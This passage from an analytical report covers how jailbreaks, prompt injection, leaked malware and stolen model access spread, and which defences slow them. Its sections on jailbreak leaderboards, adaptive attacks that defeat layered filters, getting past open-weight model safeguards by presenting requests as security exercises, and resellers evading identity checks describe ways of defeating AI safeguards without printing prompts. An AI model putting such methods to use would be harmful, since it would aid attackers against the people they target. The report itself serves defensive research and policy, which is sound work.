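| Access to DeepSeek-R1 through stolen keys | Resellers | 18 days at most, if the keys were stolen | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| Hidden instructions, as an idea | Published research | 34 months at most for an attempt, 42 for a success | The same, researchers to criminals | No general fix | Fair |
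| The prompt used on Cline | Copied from a public test | 26 days after the test became visible | Unknown | 39 days | Very good |
| AI-run hacking | Public tools and reinvention | Unknown | 11.5 months at most, or about −3 | Unknown | Disputed starting point |
| Distillation of hosted models | Published research | About 20 months | The same, researchers to companies | Unknown | Mostly from the accusers |

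### Patterns that survive the gaps

Only four of the 16 rows have a measured fix lag, and many of the other numbers are upper limits, so small differences mean little. But some differences are too large for late detection to explain.

Tools and prompts that worked as delivered usually spread fastest. DarkSword, EternalBlue, Mirai, the LockBit builder and the Cline prompt all had a new user within 26 days of becoming public. Ideas took longer, from four months for jailbreaking to almost three years for hidden instructions. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) offers an explanation. Developing an exploit takes a lot of work before it earns anything, so attackers put it off. The model predicts that people who attack at scale will prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, use only one per version of a program, and be slow to take up new ones. A leaked tool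 spares them most of the work of developing an exploit.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates how slowly ideas spread, though. A leaked tool has already been used successfully when the timing starts, whereas the timing for an idea may start before there is much to attack, as it did for prompt injection. Babuk's code also didn't spread until there was demand for it. A ready-made tool seems to spread within weeks only if people already want what it does.

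DarkSword spread privately before it leaked, so private and public spread can be compared for the same tool. Google found three users in the four and a half months between the first sighting and the leak. About four and a half months after the leak, seven or eight independent groups were using the code. Some of the increase is probably because researchers looked harder once they knew the kit existed.

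Criminals usually adopted techniques later than researchers, hobbyists or governments. One reason, according to earlier research cited by Hughes and colleagues, is that the cybercrime underground lacks the money, equipment and skills for basic research. New kinds of attack therefore mostly come from universities, security companies and governments, and criminals innovate in how they apply and sell them. GTG-2002, the extortionist who used a coding agent for break-ins before the Chinese spies did, seems to be an exception, but this actor didn't need to do basic research because Anthropic had already built the agent.

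The table also overstates how readily attacks spread, because techniques that nobody takes up rarely produce cases to study. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) cites data from FIRST, an association of security response teams, whose partners see attempts to exploit only about 2.5 to 3% of published software flaws in any 30 days. By contrast, *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found that attackers had used 93% of the critical flaws traded in a criminal market, and 62% of the less severe ones. The two studies cover different lengths of time, so their figures can't be compared exactly, but being sold in a market is evidently a good sign that an exploit will spread.

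### An S-shaped curve

New products often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few potential buyers are left. In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass described this with one equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of potential users who have adopted the product, and 1 − F is the share who haven't. The equation gives everyone who hasn't adopted it the same chance of doing so on a given day. Part of that chance, p, comes from outside sources such as news reports or publications. The other part, qF, comes from imitating existing users and grows with their number. According to *Network-Based Marketing*, Bass first tested the model on sales of 11 consumer durables.

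*Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services* (2014) explains that the number of new users per day rises to a peak and then falls if q is larger than p. If p is larger, the number falls from the start, because most people who ever adopt the product do so soon after hearing of it.

Suppose 1,000 people might use a certain jailbreak, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.1 per day. About one person picks it up from the original publication on the first day. Adoption peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) days, or about day 46, when about 25 people a day adopt it. If a popular website reports the jailbreak and makes p ten times larger, adoption peaks on about day 21. If p stays at 0.001 but users share the jailbreak only in private groups, and this halves q, the peak moves to about day 77.

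A public leak mainly raises p, since everyone can get the tool at once without knowing a previous user. Making a tool easier to use probably raises both numbers, because more of the people who hear about it can try it. The model treats the number of potential users as fixed, but it can change. For example, as companies gave their AI agents more passwords and permissions, prompt injection became worthwhile for more criminals.

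### Whether the cases could supply p and q

Estimating p and q requires the dates on which separate users adopted a technique and an estimate of the number of potential users. Mirai comes closest to meeting these requirements, because Antonakakis and colleagues' records of internet name lookups could show when each of the 33 groups of servers became active. But nobody knows exactly how many operators there were, or how many people would have considered running a botnet. Until an adoption curve starts to level off, many combinations of p, q and the number of potential users fit it about equally well, and five months of data may not be enough.

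Shen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts from far more people, with dated posts from 803 accounts. Those posts could be used to estimate p and q for posting jailbreaks, but not for using them, since most people who copied a prompt probably never posted one. DarkSword and AI-run hacking have too few known users for any estimate.

Even a good fit wouldn't prove that people learned from one another. If AI models improved every month, more attackers could work out a technique alone. The number of users would then rise much as it would if they were imitating each other, and this would inflate the estimate of q. AI-run hacking may be an example.

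There appear to be no published values of p and q for exploits or malware. The closest work is *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), which treats attackers as a population that adopts newly disclosed flaws. It compares full disclosure, in which the finder tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which the finder first tells only the software's maker or security companies. The data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to a summary on an LSE blog. Course notes from Temple University date the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

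After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster, reached more of the firms and ended sooner, but the total number was about the same. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, an earlier analysis of 960 firms, found a slight decrease in the total. In Bass's terms, full disclosure probably raised p, but it may also have led firms to protect themselves sooner. These results are nearly twenty years old, and attackers now turn flaws into exploits much faster.

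Bass's equation also doesn't account for users giving up, although people drop a jailbreak when it stops working. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) describes two theoretical models of attackers gathering around a newly discovered flaw. In one, the expected number of attackers can grow without limit. In the other, the flaw attracts fewer new attackers over time, so the expected number can rise and then fall. The second model seems more realistic for most jailbreaks on hosted models.

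### Users and exposure

The harm from an attack depends on how many people have it and on exposure, the share of targets still vulnerable. If every user is equally active, multiplying the two gives a rough measure of how much attacking goes on.

Suppose 10 people have an attack on day 0, and their number doubles every 7 days until it reaches 1,000. A fix arrives on day 14, when 40 people have the attack and every target is still vulnerable. What happens next depends on how the fix reaches the targets:

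| | Hosted model, fixed for everyone at once | Software that owners have to update | Open-weight model, never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure after day 14 | 0% | Halves every 28 days | 100% |
| Users × exposure just before the fix | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Users × exposure when users reach 1,000, between days 46 and 47 | 0 | 447 | 1,000 |
| Users × exposure on day 144 | 0 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Total over time | 303 user-days | About 23,900 user-days | No limit |

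A user-day is one person having the attack for one day while every target is vulnerable. For the hosted model, the total is the area under the users' curve until the fix:

∫₀¹⁴ 10 · 2^(t/7) dt = 10 · (7/ln 2) · (2² − 1) ≈ 303

For the software, attacks keep growing after the fix. Over 28 days, the number of users would multiply by 16 while exposure halved, so attacks would grow eightfold. The growth ends when there are no new users left. Exposure is then about 45%, so attacks peak at 447. They then halve every 28 days, but don't return to their day-14 level until day 144. The total is nearly 80 times higher than for the hosted model, even though the fix arrived on the same day for both.

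Until adoption levels off, attacks grow after a fix if adoption doubles faster than exposure halves. If owners updated quickly enough to halve exposure every 5 days, attacks would start to fall on the day of the fix, even though the number of actors using the technique was still rising.

The sudden stop at 1,000 users makes the peak too sharp. If adoption follows a smooth S-shaped curve instead, with the same starting rate and no adoption from outside sources, growth slows as fewer potential users remain. Attacks then peak at about 255 around day 57, when 75% of potential users have adopted the attack, and the rule stays the same.

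Some of the cases fit this pattern, since WannaCry, NotPetya and the criminals' use of Coruna all came well after the patches. *Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes a similar pattern in attacks on websites. Skilled hackers keep an exploit to themselves while many sites are still vulnerable, then sell or publish it when few are left. Less skilled attackers then get it in ready-made kits, and they can be numerous enough to cause a second wave of infections among the remaining sites.

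Attackers may also adapt much faster than their targets. A ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Where the rule breaks down

The hosted model's figure of 303 user-days depends on the fix stopping every version of the attack. Suppose the fix on day 14 blocks only 90% of attempts because users can reword the rest. The product drops from 40 to 4, but if the number of users keeps growing to 1,000, it reaches 100, more than before the fix. This is a realistic worry, because misspelling some of the words was enough to revive many of the old jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' tests. Some users would probably give up after the fix, though, which would reduce the final number.

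Jailbreaks that transfer between models cause a similar problem. If a jailbreak also works on a second company's model, a fix by the first company leaves that model fully exposed, and people using the jailbreak can switch to it. Attackers therefore care about the share of suitable models, across all companies, that the jailbreak still works on.

In the example, people can get the attack only from someone who already has it, so fewer users would mean slower growth. When people can reinvent the attack on their own, new users keep appearing even if every existing user stops.

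Publishing a fix can give an attack new users, because the patch shows them where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this on Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in its source code before users receive them in an update. The researchers gave Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 these fixes and up to 48 hours per attempt. The model built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer in all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

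In such a case, the number of attackers can start to grow while exposure is still 100%, because owners can't yet install the fix. But the Firefox project cost over $100,000, including the test environment and earlier attempts, and spending about as much on Google Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched on 27 October after the researchers reported it. So GLM-5.3 didn't rely on the patches alone, and closing that flaw should make similar attacks harder.

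There are also more flaws to exploit. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities, which he expects to level off eventually, but not for a long time. Each newly published flaw can start a separate race between adoption and exposure.

### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker who uses an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 doesn't need a jailbreak for Claude or ChatGPT, or an account with Anthropic or OpenAI. The further open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, the longer hosted models' safeguards can keep an ability from such attackers.

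By the newest estimate, open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best hosted models in hacking ability. Barry published the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on 16 October 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of several cybersecurity tests into one scale. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best hosted models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

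In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released in most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 matched hosted models that were four months older. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI, the US government's testing center, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a model released four months earlier.

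The gap doesn't seem to have widened between July and October, although the October figure is higher. AISI compares release dates, while Epoch AI counts back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method it was about four to five months behind. The best open-weight model falls further behind every month until somebody releases a better one, so an attacker's disadvantage depends on the date.

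The estimated lag of open-weight models also depends on what the tests measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimated lags in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on material from the public tests, so the longer estimate could be more accurate for general ability.

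*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that models with capabilities similar to Claude Mythos Preview's have now reached malicious actors, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The capabilities are similar but not equal, since GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's scale and Mythos Preview scored 165.

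The lag is partly a developer's choice. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, July 2026). In October, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). But attackers can use whichever open-weight model suits them best, and Moonshot's decision doesn't affect copies of GLM-5.3.

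Anthropic accuses Zhipu of copying GLM-5.3's hacking skills from an American model, but Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the model's progress is "really not a distillation story". If Interconnects is right, much of the lag is the time Zhipu needed to develop similar abilities itself, rather than the time they took to spread from an American company.

### Attackers who can skip jailbreaking

Open-weight models have some safeguards, but attackers can easily bypass them. AISI reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few repeated attempts. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this comparison. But Ament and colleagues met no refusals from GLM-5.3 after describing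 their Firefox attacks as a security exercise.

Jailbreaking the best hosted model therefore gives an attacker who could use either a hosted or an open-weight model a lead of perhaps four to seven months. As with new iPhone exploits, that lead is probably worth more to spies than to ordinary criminals, who can often wait for an open-weight model with the same abilities.

Lower costs could also push attackers towards open-weight models. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, so running it privately takes expensive hardware. Many attackers would have to rent it from a hosting company, which could keep records of their requests and close their accounts. Only attackers who run their own copy can count on the attack working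 forever, as in the last column of the example.

Even for them, a working model is of little use without vulnerable targets. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and the exposure example suggests how much they could do. Suppose defenders used a new hosted model to find a flaw, released a fix the same day, and exposure then halved every 28 days. About 5% of targets would still be vulnerable after four months, when an open-weight model might be able to find the same flaw, and about 0.5% after seven. These figures assume owners keep installing updates at a steady rate. Some owners never install them, and others can't because the maker no longer supports their software.

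## Where defenders can slow the spread

Installing updates protects the targets of an attack. Defenders can also act earlier, while a technique is still spreading or before any outsider knows it.

### Keeping attack tools from leaking

Insiders were behind several of the leaks, including those of Babuk's code and, according to LockBit, LockBit's own builder. An organisation can reduce this risk by limiting who can copy a complete tool and recording who does. Nobody knows how many leaks such rules prevent, because prevented leaks leave no evidence. The rules also can't protect a tool once its owner uses it. Buckeye, for example, probably rebuilt DoublePulsar from a recorded attack rather than stealing it from storage.

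A collection of tested jailbreak techniques is the nearest thing in AI security to an exploit stockpile. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, put together 67 of these techniques to compare the safeguards of four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI Security Leaderboard* but withheld the operational details. They gave AI companies the full version before publication and offer it on request to governments, developers and established researchers.

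Withholding the exact wording of an attack prompt mainly delays people who can only copy it. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public prompts to work less well because companies block the ones that circulate widely, so they usually wrote a new version based on the idea behind each prompt. A skilled attacker could do the same from a good published description that omits the prompt itself.

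### Publication or delay

The usual compromise is private disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The attack on Cline is evidence for both publication and secrecy, because Cline acted on Khan's findings only after he published them, but by then an attacker had copied his publicly visible test prompt.

Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. It acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build exploits from public reports and patches, so it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. The earlier study of alerts at 960 firms is inconclusive on who benefits more, since full disclosure made attacks happen sooner but left their total number about the same.

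Delaying disclosure is safer when nobody else is likely to find the technique in the meantime. Researchers have estimated that other people find 5.7% to 20% of software flaws within a year. At those rates, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw during a 90-day delay is between 1.4% and 5.4%. Others are much more likely to rediscover a jailbreak that an expert can find in seven hours. A developer can also fix a hosted model for everyone at once, so it needs less time than a company whose customers have to install updates. Both points favor short delays for jailbreaks, probably weeks rather than months. If a jailbreak also works on open-weight models, no delay is long enough for developers to fix every copy.

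Bug bounties pay people to report the flaws they find. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that testers in an external bounty programme for Fable 5 spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If such testers found one every 330 hours on average, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours, so people of their ability probably need more than 330 hours on average. The best specialists may be much faster, since the UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours.

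After the June suspension, Anthropic opened a reporting programme on the HackerOne platform and said it would create a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Reporting programmes only help if people who find jailbreaks would rather report them than sell them. As safeguards improve, working jailbreaks become more valuable to criminals, so companies may have to pay more for them.

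### Closing the places where people share

Reddit's ban on its largest jailbreaking forum resembles an earlier forum closure whose effects are well measured. In October 2016, HackForums closed its section for booters, websites that carry out DDoS attacks for a fee, typically $10 to $20 a month. The closure followed a phone call between the site's owner and an FBI agent, and came four weeks after Mirai's source code appeared on the site. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) found that the closure reduced attacks worldwide for 13 weeks. Sellers moved to their own Discord and Telegram channels, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025).

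Reddit's ban on a jailbreak forum may have reduced misuse less than shutting down a booter (a DDoS-for-hire service) does. People who have saved a jailbreak prompt can keep using it after the forum closes, but a booter's customers have to find a seller.

Removing search results also makes sellers harder to find. Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and booters have since almost disappeared from search engines. This probably hinders newcomers more than existing customers, who may already follow a seller's Telegram channel.

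### Accounts and keys

A company that knows who its customers are can refuse some of them and give others more access. With a reliable nationality check, Anthropic might not have had to cut off every Fable 5 user in June. Anthropic also tries to stop Fable 5 from doing penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and developing exploits, until it can limit such work to "known good actors". Better identity checks would therefore help defenders whose legitimate requests Fable 5 now blocks.

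Attackers can get around these checks by buying access through a reseller, because only the reseller has to pass them. The checks also do little to stop the use of stolen accounts, which are already tied to real customers' identities.

Owners can protect their API keys by keeping them out of public code, cancelling exposed keys and setting spending limits. Customers of one proxy that Sysdig watched used roughly $11,000 worth of AI a day. If every stolen key had been limited to $100 a day, the reseller running the proxy would have needed about 110 keys to supply that much. Low limits would do less against an attacker such as GTG-50029, who had a scanner to find more keys.

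### How long police action works

Booters are a useful guide to what police could achieve against sellers of jailbroken chatbots and stolen access, since both booters and these sellers let unskilled customers pay for something they couldn't do themselves. Researchers count booter attacks with decoy servers that attackers try to exploit, and with the totals that booters publish on their websites. They then compare each week's count with the number expected from the season and the longer trend.

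| Action | Effect on attacks | Duration | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | Fewer worldwide | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The NCA buys Google advertisements warning that DDoS attacks are illegal, December 2017 to June 2018 | Attacks on Britain level off while those on other countries rise | About as long as the campaign | Collier and colleagues |
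| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | Down by a third | At least 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI and its partners seize 49 addresses, December 2022 | Down by 20 to 40% | About six weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| They seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear change | – | Vu and colleagues |

Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from highly publicised court cases. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) was less positive about the 2018 seizures, concluding that they hadn't helped victims. Within three days, one booter's new address was among the world's million most popular websites, and the servers that booters misuse to amplify their attacks probably stayed online.

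More than half of the sites that police seized in December 2022 also returned, typically within a day. But the new addresses attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones, and 23 of the 48 services never came back. The operation may have reduced attacks by less than the table suggests, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks, survived both rounds.

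The NCA also ran fake booters that warned people who registered. These drew about 7,000 visits in two months, and some forum users began telling each other to stay away from such sites. The Cambridge researchers' *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would be a win.

The 2024 operation against LockBit had a longer effect. In February, police seized 34 servers and 1,000 decryption keys, arrested two of the group's partners and published what they had learned on the group's own website. In May, they identified its leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, and governments imposed sanctions on him. The NCA reported that monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since February (ITPro, *LockBit mastermind unmasked by law enforcement*). GBHackers (2024) reported that the number of active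 partners had dropped from 194 to 69. An NCA official told Computer Weekly that the operation worked because police combined several measures in a planned sequence and publicised what they had done.

*From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, analyses a database that hackers stole from LockBit and published in May 2025. It calculates that 11.5% of attacks between December 2024 and April 2025 led to a payment, compared with 54% before the operation. The drop may be exaggerated. The lower figure matches 18 payments out of 156 ransomware programs built by partners for particular companies, and some of those programs may never have infected anyone. The database also came from a basic version of the service that partners could join for $777, so these partners may have been less experienced than LockBit's earlier ones.

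Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* reports that some of LockBit's partners went to competitors, and that breaches by the Play group rose from 5 in January 2024 to 43 in March, then fell to 25 in April. LockBit's leader remained free, and the group released a new version of its ransomware in September 2025, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025*.

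In the first quarter of 2026, LockBit was the fourth most active ransomware group, with 163 published victims, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026). That was about 8% of all published victims, compared with 20 to 30% before the operation. LockBit was still weaker two years later, but ransomware as a whole had not weakened. The total of 2,122 victims was the second-highest ever for a first quarter.

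LockBit probably suffered longer than the booters because its partners risked prison and had to trust the group with their identities. Someone who pays a few dollars for a jailbroken chatbot risks much less and can easily switch to another seller. For that market, the booters' recovery within weeks or a few months is probably the better guide.

### Filters and fast retraining

Developers of hosted models can block a technique after it is widely known. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence on criminal forums that models' safeguards were helping to keep new AI-related harms from growing. But developers have to keep updating these safeguards as attackers change their methods.

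*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested whether a company could react quickly to each new jailbreak instead of trying to build a perfect defense. The study used six kinds of jailbreak against three models, including GPT-4o. A filter checked each request before it reached the model.

The researchers gave the defense one successful example of each kind of jailbreak. Another language model then made 1,000 attempts to write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The researchers trained the filter on the results, along with harmless requests, and tested it on new attacks. On average, the attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same kinds of jailbreak and more than 15 for altered versions, such as one using a different cipher. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

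When the researchers trained the filter only on the original jailbreaks, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of generated variants. One of the four other defenses they tried looked for telltale patterns in the text. It worked well against the original kinds of jailbreak but much less well against altered versions.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the company would notice successful jailbreaks afterwards. They warned that rapid response isn't enough if a single answer could cause serious harm. Rapid response is better suited to stopping misuse that takes many exchanges, because the company has time to react. The researchers altered their attacks but didn't keep revising them in response to the retrained filter, as a determined attacker would.

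Newer tests have included such adaptive attacks. FAR.AI's *Model Evaluation* page describes a July 2025 test against several layers of filters. Conventional attacks never succeeded, but an attack that worked through the layers one by one succeeded 71% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking is also adaptive. Attacks like these tend to produce many blocked requests, so a company can watch for accounts with unusually many. Attackers can make this harder by spreading requests over many accounts, which resellers can supply.

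A new filter can take weeks, as it did after Amazon's report on Fable 5. Correcting a filter that blocks too much also takes time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes several weeks of rewriting the biology filter's rules, consulting experts and retraining the filter to allow more harmless work.

### Warning other companies and governments

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, all of those companies need to know about it. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives its members a way to warn each other. In March 2025, it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in models and worrying capabilities. There appears to be no public record of how many jailbreaks they have shared, or how quickly.

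Peng and colleagues' results suggest that companies may not need to share much. If one successful example is enough to train a filter against similar attacks, a company can pass on that example without handing over its customers' conversations.

Companies also share information with governments. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to notify US agencies of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test new safeguards, and send them its threat reports before publication. It also agreed to take part in a government clearinghouse for software flaws, set up under a presidential order of 2 June. Anthropic promised to act quickly but set no deadlines. In Amazon's case, passing on the warning took at most three days, far less time than developing the fix.

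Each additional company that learns of a jailbreak could leak it. If each of ten companies has a 2% chance of leaking it before the others have fixed it, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. For a jailbreak that works on only one company's model, that risk may outweigh the benefit of telling the others.

Competition can also discourage sharing. A company may not want its rivals to know about its weaknesses, and it may gain customers if a rival has to take a model offline. Competition law is more likely to prevent companies from agreeing on which customers to refuse than from warning each other about a specific jailbreak. This could make resellers harder to stop, because a ban by one company does little if the others keep serving them.

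### What the weakest model changes

Timm and colleagues' comparison shows how much an attacker can gain by switching models. They combined their 67 techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, or hacking. To save money, they first tried each jailbreak on a few requests and dropped those that failed on more than half.

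| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among the tester's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The tester's experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the tester's jailbreaks were universal, compared with only 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and about 2%. The tester and the random search had the same techniques available, so much of the advantage came from knowing which ones to combine. Someone who learned only that could save a lot of work, even without receiving any finished prompts.

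The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and the comparison left out adaptive attacks, which might have worked on the two stronger models. The reported number of successful jailbreaks is probably too low, because a manual check of 600 answers found that the automated graders had missed about 24% of the real successes. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

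*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models that attackers can reach. This is true for tasks that the models with weaker safeguards can do. If Grok 4.5 can help with an attack as well as Fable 5 can, an attacker blocked by Fable 5's stronger safeguards may just use Grok instead. But if only Fable 5 is capable enough, its safeguards still matter, however easy Grok is to jailbreak. The comparison covers the models' safeguards but not their abilities, so it doesn't show how many attack tasks only Fable 5 can help with.

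F5 Labs (2026) compared open-weight and hosted models in July. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 in ability but scored only about 47 on a security scale where Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93. Grok 4.3, a hosted model, scored even lower, at 16. Still, Grok's developer can improve its safeguards for every user, which Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, can't do.

FAR.AI argues that the gaps it found in hosted models are fixable, because other companies already defend against the same kinds of attack. It has published a minimum standard that governments could require when they buy AI systems. There is some evidence that a developer can close such a gap quickly. FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

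### Which controls fit which kind of spread

How much a control helps depends on what is spreading and on whether the attacker needs a hosted model.

| What spreads | Controls most likely to help | How attackers get around them | If the attacker uses an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idea for a jailbreak | Delayed publication; filters trained on many variants | Reinventing it, or adapting it to the filter | Delay may help, but the attacker can avoid the developer's filters |
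| A ready-made jailbreak prompt | Private disclosure; fast retraining; warnings to other companies | Rewording it, or switching models | A prompt that works keeps working |
| Exploits and malware code | Strict custody before a leak; software updates afterwards | Copying a tool in use, or attacking computers without the update | Updates still protect the targets |
| Access to a model | Identity checks, spending limits, account bans and police action | New accounts, stolen keys and other resellers | No account needed, unless the attacker rents the model from a hosting company |
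| Hidden instructions in pages and files | Limits on what an AI agent may do without approval | Finding an agent with more permissions | The agent's owner can still limit its permissions |
| A model's answers, for distillation | Action against whole groups of accounts; defenses that make the answers less useful for training | Buying other customers' conversations | Anyone can collect the answers freely |

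When an attacker jailbreaks an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer can't see the requests, close an account or install a new filter. The attacker can also interfere directly with how the model produces its answers, which users of a hosted model usually can't do.

FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek's V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for their tests, and other open-weight models to rate them, because commercial models often refused. Their purpose was legitimate, but DeepSeek cannot stop a criminal from using a jailbroken copy too.

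The developer can limit such a model only before releasing it, by reducing its dangerous abilities, as Moonshot said it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. After release, defenders can ask hosting companies to refuse suspicious customers, and police can pursue the people who carry out attacks. Defenders can also reduce exposure to hacking by getting owners to update their systems sooner, which helps whichever model an attacker uses.
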